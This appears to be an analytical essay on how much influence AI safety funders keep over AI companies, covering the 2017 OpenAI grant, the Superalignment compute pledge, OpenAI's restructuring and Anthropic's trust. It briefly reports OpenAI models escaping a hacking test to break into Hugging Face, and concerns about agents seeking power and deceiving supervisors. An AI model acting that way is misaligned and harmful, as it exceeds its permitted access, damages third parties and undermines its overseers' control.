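In 2024, Stephen Fowler argued that the grant had been an obvious mistake from the start. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that Fowler hadn't shown this. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, prediction market bettors thought he might well stay out. If Altman had stayed out, Shlegeris wrote, Fowler would probably not have called the grant's effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming.

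Prices on the betting site Polymarket support him. Traders could buy shares that would pay $1 if Altman was chief executive again by the end of 2023, so a price of 10 cents implied a 10 per cent chance. The price was 10 cents on Monday 20 November, after news that Emmett Shear would take over, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported that it moved between 18 and about 50 cents during Monday and reached 55 by the next day. One trader with a large winning position had paid an average of 65 cents per share, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023), which implied a roughly one in three chance that Altman would stay out.

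These traders didn't necessarily know much. Only 225 people traded the contract, according to *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI*, and a price that rises from 10 cents to 55 cents in a day mostly reflects the latest news.

They were also betting on whether Altman would get his job back, not on whether the board would keep control. By Monday morning Microsoft had offered to hire him. If he had gone there with most of OpenAI's staff, people who bet against his return would have won, but the board would have been left with a nearly empty company. On 18 November a forum member who thought the grant still looked like a good bet had expressed a similar fear, that Altman and Greg Brockman would start a less careful laboratory, or return and remove the safety-minded directors.

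Fowler said the betting odds had changed his view only slightly, because Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the average trader did. But the traders could have known about Microsoft's $13 billion investment and the $86 billion valuation, which Open Philanthropy couldn't have known about in 2017.

A bigger limitation is that the odds cover only the last of the five factors. By the time anyone could bet on Altman's return, sympathetic directors already had votes, had learned enough to act, and had acted. A funder in 2017 had to allow for the chance that any of these steps would fail. Raising *upheld* from 0.3 to 0.5 in the earlier illustrative table lifts the surviving share from 3.6 to 6 per cent. Even at 0.9, the traders' most optimistic figure for the board, the share is only 10.8 per cent. Shlegeris's reply is a good answer to the charge that the grant was obviously hopeless,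 but most of the discount remains.

He is also right that one lost gamble is weak evidence about the odds. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that such dismissals stand 50 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time, an average of 27.5 per cent. One reversal should lower that estimate to about 20.5 per cent. The funder can learn more from how the board lost than from the fact that it lost, because employees with valuable shares and a large partner ready to hire them could defeat the next board too.

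### What became of the computing pledge

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt praised the grant partly for its advisory influence. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI noticeably easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, but OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment research did specify an amount.

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to do much more of it. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.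 OpenAI gave itself four years and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

The team lasted less than eleven months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20 per cent. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

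It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its word. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody explained how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Even on the 5 per cent schedule, the team was due only a little over 4 per cent by the time it closed, so the shortfall doesn't prove a breach. The rejected requests are stronger evidence of one. Closing the team also suggests that OpenAI didn't plan to deliver most of the computing power later, since it would still have needed a team to use it.

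OpenAI later told a group of US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that OpenAI was still honoring it. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI is not known to have published figures showing how much of that computing power it has used.

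Losing a separate team did not necessarily hurt the research. OpenAI moved the researchers into its main research division, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside a new model's developers may find it easier to get their ideas used, but their share of chips is less protected when a product needs the same ones. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile 2026 review by campaigners, lists Superalignment as one of four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years.

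Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and he never returned to work after the board crisis. Five of the sources said the team's shortages of computing power got worse after the crisis, though another thought they had been bad from the beginning. If the five are right, the board's failed attempt to use its decisive influence also reduced the advisory influence of OpenAI's safety researchers.

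The team did leave some results behind, publishing experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. But a lack of chips kept it from testing its more ambitious ideas. Karnofsky had also left OpenAI's board nearly two years before the pledge, so little of the credit belongs to the grant. A promise won by persuasion can lapse as easily as a board seat, so a funder estimating the value of advice should count what the company eventually does.

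### The nonprofit's control outlives the directors

OpenAI's legal structure has held up better. Since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled the for-profit company, and OpenAI was legally committed to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that made charitable grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware refused to accept the plan. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, though OpenAI won important concessions in return.

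By then, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had been off the board for nearly two years, and Open Philanthropy had no known representative on it. The power that Toner and McCauley had used in 2023 still existed because it belonged to the charity, and the two states could defend the charity's purpose whoever its directors were.

Elon Musk had no document that put a condition on his gifts. The two states could rely on OpenAI's legal documents, which set out its charitable purpose, so they didn't need to prove what anyone had said in 2017.

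The attorneys general also had an easier task than the directors. The directors could replace Altman only if hundreds of employees kept working under someone else. The attorneys general only had to withhold consent from a change OpenAI wanted, and a mass resignation could not override their refusal. A power to block a change that the company needs permission to make is therefore more likely to be upheld than a power that depends on employees' cooperation.

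But state officials have their own priorities, and they settled for less than full control. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the 2024 plan, thought the result was far better than that plan but a terrible loss compared with what OpenAI was founded to be. He credited public campaigners with giving the officials the courage to resist a very well-funded opponent. Without that pressure, the legal right might have been much less useful.

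Safety funders can't take much credit for the right itself. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit before Open Philanthropy funded it. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019, and he may have argued for keeping the nonprofit in charge, but nobody has said publicly that he did.

The episode is more useful for valuing future deals. In the illustrative table, a company grants the right 80 per cent of the time, but the right takes full effect only 3.6 per cent of the time. In the other 76.4 per cent of cases, the funder gets a right that later fails. If a state had a one-in-five chance of stepping in in those cases, and typically saved a third of the right's value, the surviving share would rise by about 5.1 percentage points to 8.7 per cent, more than double the original figure. This applies only when the right is part of a charity's legal purpose, because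 an attorney general is unlikely to defend a funder's claim to an ordinary board seat.

### When the prize is enormous

Open Philanthropy made the grant in 2017 knowing it was unlikely to succeed, and a forum member defended it in similar terms in the debate over Fowler's criticism. He still didn't think it was such a bad decision to pay $30 million for a seat at what became the leading AI company, with an unusual structure that could have worked.

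If the full influence would do as much good as $10 billion spent on the best alternative, a surviving share of 3.6 per cent is worth $360 million. A $20 million gift then looks like a bargain, even though the influence will probably fail. A heavy discount alone is therefore not a good reason to reject a gift.

But the same reasoning would justify the gift even if only 0.2 per cent of the influence survived, and nobody can tell 0.2 per cent from 0.02 per cent using a handful of past cases. No realistic amount of bad experience would change the decision of a funder who reasons this way, so the funder could accept an offer from almost any leading AI company, including one that had already broken its promises to somebody else.

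Large stakes also increase the possible harm, because if a company's conduct matters this much, so does speeding the company up. Harm equal to 4 per cent of the same $10 billion would be $400 million, more than the influence is worth. The price of the gift hardly matters at such stakes, and the funder has to ask whether the gift is more likely to make the company safer or faster.

The importance of AI alone doesn't justify the $10 billion figure, which measures influence against the best other use of the money. If the future depends on AI, other uses become more valuable too. Fowler pointed out that $30 million could have paid for an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, for about a decade. To reach $10 billion, a funder would have to believe that a full say over one company would do 500 times as much good as spending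 the $20 million on a similar organisation.

### Safety measures that competitors copy

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, now puts much of his hope in influence that doesn't depend on votes. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he argued that a leading AI company can take a promising safety measure, find out what goes wrong with it in practice, and make it cheap enough for competitors to adopt. A company with a reputation for responsibility may also recruit more easily, which pressures the others to improve. It can also tell the world how its most powerful models behave. He acknowledged that his ties to Anthropic meant he was not neutral.

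Karnofsky's model for this was a campaign in which activists funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. Karnofsky put compliance at around 50 per cent, maybe more. That is a much better record than safety funders have had with AI companies, and it fits Fowler's view that promises are more reliable when breaking them isn't very profitable. Karnofsky expected AI companies to be more willing than food companies to ignore protesters, so 50 per cent may be too optimistic for them.

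Karnofsky conceded that if nobody copies Anthropic, its precautions will achieve little, because other companies will have models about as good. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that the least careful of the leading companies could determine the outcome even if several others improved. Karnofsky thought that the side with most of the resources usually wins, so the AI systems of careful companies could probably contain those of careless ones, though he acknowledged that this depends on the careless companies being behind. He also thought that reducing the risk to a low level would require government action.

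A critic writing in 2026 doubted that much of this work makes a difference. Accidents drive away AI companies' customers and attract lawsuits, so the companies will pay for safety work until another dollar would earn more spent on capabilities. Someone who does or funds that work mostly saves them money they would have spent anyway. The work may also reduce pressure for regulation, because fewer small accidents mean less public alarm. The critic made exceptions for ambitious research with no commercial use yet, and for people who care enough about catastrophic risks to do a better job than the company would have settled for.

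OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 fits this argument. In July some of its models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August another model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical risk of cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for its riskiest work. This 20 per cent applies to only part of OpenAI's work, so it isn't comparable in size to the 2023 pledge. But OpenAI accepted these measures within weeks of an embarrassing accident, after refusing its own safety team's requests in calmer times. There is no sign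 that a safety funder was involved.

However, companies can adopt a measure quickly only if somebody has already made it work. Inventing one may take years, and competitors who paid nothing can copy the result, so each company has a reason to leave the job to others. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest for measures that are expensive to develop and cheap to use, and weakest for routine work that customers already demand, such as training a chatbot to refuse obviously harmful requests. If a funder's support produces a measure two years before a company would have developed it anyway, the funder should count two years of benefit.

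Even then, the benefit counts in the calculation only if the funder helped cause it, and Anthropic's founders would probably have worked on safety no matter who invested.

### Successes that nobody reports

Failed attempts at influence are easier to find than successful ones, because a director who talks a chief executive out of a bad idea has good reason to keep quiet about it. If outsiders heard about 80 per cent of the failures and only 20 per cent of the successes, for example, attempts that succeeded half the time would appear to succeed only 20 per cent of the time.

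Some failures also stay hidden. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. If outsiders hear about only 40 per cent of the failures, the same true rate appears in the record as 33 per cent, so the record needs a smaller correction. Funders like to announce their successes, yet Open Philanthropy is not known to have published any concrete ones from its partnership with OpenAI.

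The correction for hidden successes applies mostly to advisory influence. A board can't dismiss a famous chief executive in secret, so hidden successes are a poor reason to raise the estimate for that kind of action.

### How far the estimate should move

The earlier example of a $20 million gift, which fell $7.3 million short, shows how much difference these arguments can make.

A more generous funder might put the chance that an action stands at 0.5, closer to the betting odds, and assume that the right is part of a charity's purpose and that a state may defend it. About 10.9 per cent of the decisive influence then survives, worth $5.5 million. That is three times the original value, but still a discount of 89 per cent. If hidden successes justify raising the value of the advice by a third, it rises from about $10.9 million to $14.6 million. The influence and advice are then worth just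 over $20 million together, so the gift breaks even before the funder counts any harm from faster research or muted criticism. With an ordinary board seat that no state would defend, the gift falls about $2.4 million short of breaking even.

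## How newer governance arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI change the estimate

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted legal documents that limit their managers' power. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model. No safety funder holds either power. A funder therefore has to estimate how likely the trust or the committee is to stop a dangerous decision, and how much its own support would increase that likelihood.

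### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors give some weight to the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders created a trust because this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this majority is four of the seven directors.

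The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the group looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems fair because none of the four made a career in AI safety. They can still ask good questions, but they will depend heavily on specialists to judge the answers.

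Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees now elect their successors and serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the others could lose the seat within a year. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he did anything improper, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares.

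The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted on 7 October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

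### What the founders' votes decide

In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Since the listing on 19 November, a company the founders own has held a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

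Issuing more stock can't dilute this share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say.

Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A safety funder that buys the stock today therefore gets almost no decisive influence, far less than Jaan Tallinn could have had from the board seat he turned down.

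In the filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." If the main danger is impatient investors pushing the company to cut corners, the structure is a good defence. But the Amodeis also run the company, as chief executive and president, and Daniela Amodei chairs its board. If the founders make a dangerous decision, only the trust's directors can outvote them.

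The founders can't abolish the trust on their own. In the September charter, loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, and concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

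Anthropic gives employees a class of stock that gives them votes on a few matters but no money, and they lose it if they join a competitor. Their votes protect the trust from founders who want to get rid of it, since the founders would have to persuade the staff. The votes would protect it much less in a crisis like OpenAI's, where nearly the whole staff wanted the chief executive back. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's could lawfully vote with the founders to remove the trust.

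### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The prospectus does rule out the trustees, because it denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes.

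To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with others who agreed. Those directors would then have to instruct management. That could work for a dispute that lasts months, but a model might be on sale before the trustees had chosen new directors. The September charter did require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. In loops's interpretation, this requirement was meant to give the trust time to object through its directors.

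The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both got their seats from the trust, though loops inferred this in Liddell's case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic is therefore exempt from having an independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

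### The 2025 settlement at OpenAI

The October 2025 restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of it with a 26 per cent stake. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

The same memorandum covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally an internal group assesses the risks, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. The committee doesn't have to approve each release, so to stop one it has to notice a problem and intervene. This power is still much more precise than anything in the published terms of the 2017 grant, and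 using it doesn't require dismissing a popular chief executive.

California officials are also entitled to meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their oversight. California can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement. Anthropic has no known equivalent.

The greatest weakness is that the two boards overlap. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* campaign. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano. If the Foundation considered removing the company's board, the nine would be voting on their own removal. Even if Kolter and Christiano both favored removal, they would need four of the nine for a majority. In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin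 Vince, to both boards.

The campaigners, who are openly hostile to OpenAI, also object to its business with companies its leaders have invested in. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras, and D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's four members when the settlement took effect. A member of a committee that can halt a product shouldn't profit from the sale of the chips that run it, even though a director can own shares in a supplier without letting that affect safety decisions.

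Even directors with no investments of their own have a charity's wealth to consider. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's assets included about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. If halting a release cut the value of that equity by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in grants that year. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

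### Christiano's seat and Karnofsky's

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if it "rises to the occasion." He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, which could make them far more capable within months. He also thinks current training methods could give AI agents a motive to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wants developers to slow down when necessary, publish evidence about their safeguards and work towards common standards.

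The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who was not on the company's board, and the Foundation did so with less than two months left. OpenAI was also facing an uproar over the agents that had broken into Hugging Face that July. The timing is good evidence that OpenAI would not have created the seat out of enthusiasm for oversight. But it doesn't explain why the Foundation chose Christiano, who had publicly warned about AI takeover for years, when another banker would have met the requirement.

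The seat Open Philanthropy obtained for Holden Karnofsky in 2017 came with a $30 million grant. Christiano's position exists because a state required it, so OpenAI can't quietly drop the requirement when it no longer needs a funder's money. But the Foundation chose him, and no safety funder is known to have had a say in the choice or to have any right to name his successor. The requirement protects an independent seat, but his fellow directors can presumably remove him from it, as OpenAI's directors removed Brockman from the board in 2023.

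He should also be able to learn more than OpenAI's outside directors did in 2022. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, and the settlement entitles the nonprofit to information from the company and access to its employees. Karnofsky had a director's general rights and planned weekly visits, which lapsed when he left. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so he is unusually well qualified to understand what he is shown.

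Karnofsky had one vote on a board that could dismiss the chief executive but had no special procedure for stopping a product. Christiano sits on a small committee that can stop one. If the committee's four members from November 2025 all still serve, he needs only two of them to agree with him. His vote counts for more there than on the full board, where he is one of eleven.

But he worries most about what happens inside the company. AI agents can speed up AI research or deceive the people supervising them before OpenAI releases anything. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee's wider power to change safety procedures may be more useful, provided its members hear about a risky experiment before it starts.

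### The five factors at both companies

In this table, a power is "documented" if legal filings or good reporting show that it exists, and "untested" if nobody outside the companies has seen how it works in a serious dispute.

| Factor | Anthropic | OpenAI | What neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Documented: the trust elects and removes four of seven directors. Unclear: who has the last word on a release. | Documented: the Foundation appoints and removes all company directors, and its committee can halt a release. | A new funder gets no share of these powers. |
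| Kept | Documented: the trust's share has no expiry date. Untested: whether founders and employees would overrule the trust. | Documented: the state must hear of changes that could weaken its oversight. Untested: whether a dissenting director would keep the seat. | Overseers mostly choose their own colleagues, and companies can offer them jobs. |
| Informed | Documented: the September charter required advance notice of some major steps. Untested: whether trustees hear about problems in time. | Documented: the nonprofit is entitled to information and access to staff. Untested: whether part-time members can make use of it. | Managers know far more than the people overseeing them. |
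| Used | Documented: the trust has appointed directors. Untested: removing one, or overruling management. | Documented: the Foundation added an independent director. Untested: halting a release. | Intervening can cost overseers their seats and their access. |
| Upheld | Untested: whether staff would accept a decision against the founders. | Documented: the state can enforce the agreement. Untested: how staff and investors would react to a halt. | Employees own valuable shares, and the companies need enormous amounts of capital. |

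### Has anyone used these powers against management?

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, its directors outvoting the founders, or OpenAI's committee halting a release. The companies have sometimes accepted delays. Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but nothing public shows that the trust or the committee forced either decision.

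They may have had some influence in private. Aprill cautions that outsiders can't easily judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. A funder can give some credit for possible private influence, but the lack of visible disputes could mean either that the overseer is weak or that the company respects it.

A lack of staff could explain why the committee has not intervened. It began with four part-time members and no permanent employees. In November 2025, Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against OpenAI's earlier restructuring plan, urged it to hire its own staff. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate resources, and the *OpenAI Report Card* questions whether it has done so. The Foundation hired more people in 2026, but it also has a very large grantmaking programme, so the hiring doesn't show whether the committee has enough staff.

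### Shares and capital

Lévesque (2026) compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. She concluded that all three ultimately follow the market and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest." She argues that building AI requires so much money that a company's legal form makes little difference to its incentives. "Any" is an overstatement, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted costly delays, but she is right that neither company's structure removes the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Neither company appears to have responded publicly to her report.

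Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million shares, by Lichtenberg's count, so every $10 fall in the share price takes about $2.4 billion off each founder's holding. Many employees own shares too, and a public listing lets them see within minutes how much news of a delay reduces the value of their shares.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing after expenses (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). With that much cash, it can survive a three-month delay. But the money would cover little more than a quarter of the $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases listed in its filing (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), so Anthropic still needs fast-growing sales or new investors.

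Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips, and another that lets Google tie funding to Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock the day after the listing. A halted release could therefore reduce Anthropic's access to credit as well as its income, and that risk could worry a director even if these companies had no vote.

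OpenAI's directors face a similar problem with Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and could again offer jobs to OpenAI's researchers.

### A revised estimate

The new structures improve some factors much more than others. Both powers exist in writing, so *granted* is close to 1. Rough guesses for both companies are 0.7 for *kept* and 0.6 for *informed*. *Used* should be lower than the 0.5 in the earlier illustrative table, because Anthropic's trustees can act only through directors and most of OpenAI's directors would be restraining a company they also govern. For both, 0.3 seems a reasonable guess.

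The largest difference is in *upheld*. If the trust's directors tried to overrule Anthropic's founders, they might meet the same resistance as OpenAI's board did, so 0.3 is still sensible. OpenAI's committee has a narrower power and a state's support, which might justify 0.6. That figure already includes the state's support, so a funder shouldn't add a separate allowance for it.

On these guesses, about 3.8 per cent of the trust's decisive influence survives and about 7.6 per cent of the committee's, compared with 3.6 per cent in the earlier table. Both discounts stay above 90 per cent, mainly because nobody has seen either body oppose management. If OpenAI's committee hired its own experts and blocked one important release, a funder might double its estimate of *used* to 0.6, which would raise the surviving share to about 15 per cent.

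Little of this would support a new investment. Anthropic's trust and California's memorandum exist whether or not another safety funder buys shares, so a funder that invests today adds almost nothing to their power. It could add more by paying for something the overseers lack, such as independent technical advice, if they would accept it. If such advice raised the committee's chance of acting from 0.3 to 0.4, the surviving share would rise from 7.6 to about 10 per cent, and the funder could claim credit for the difference without giving OpenAI any money.
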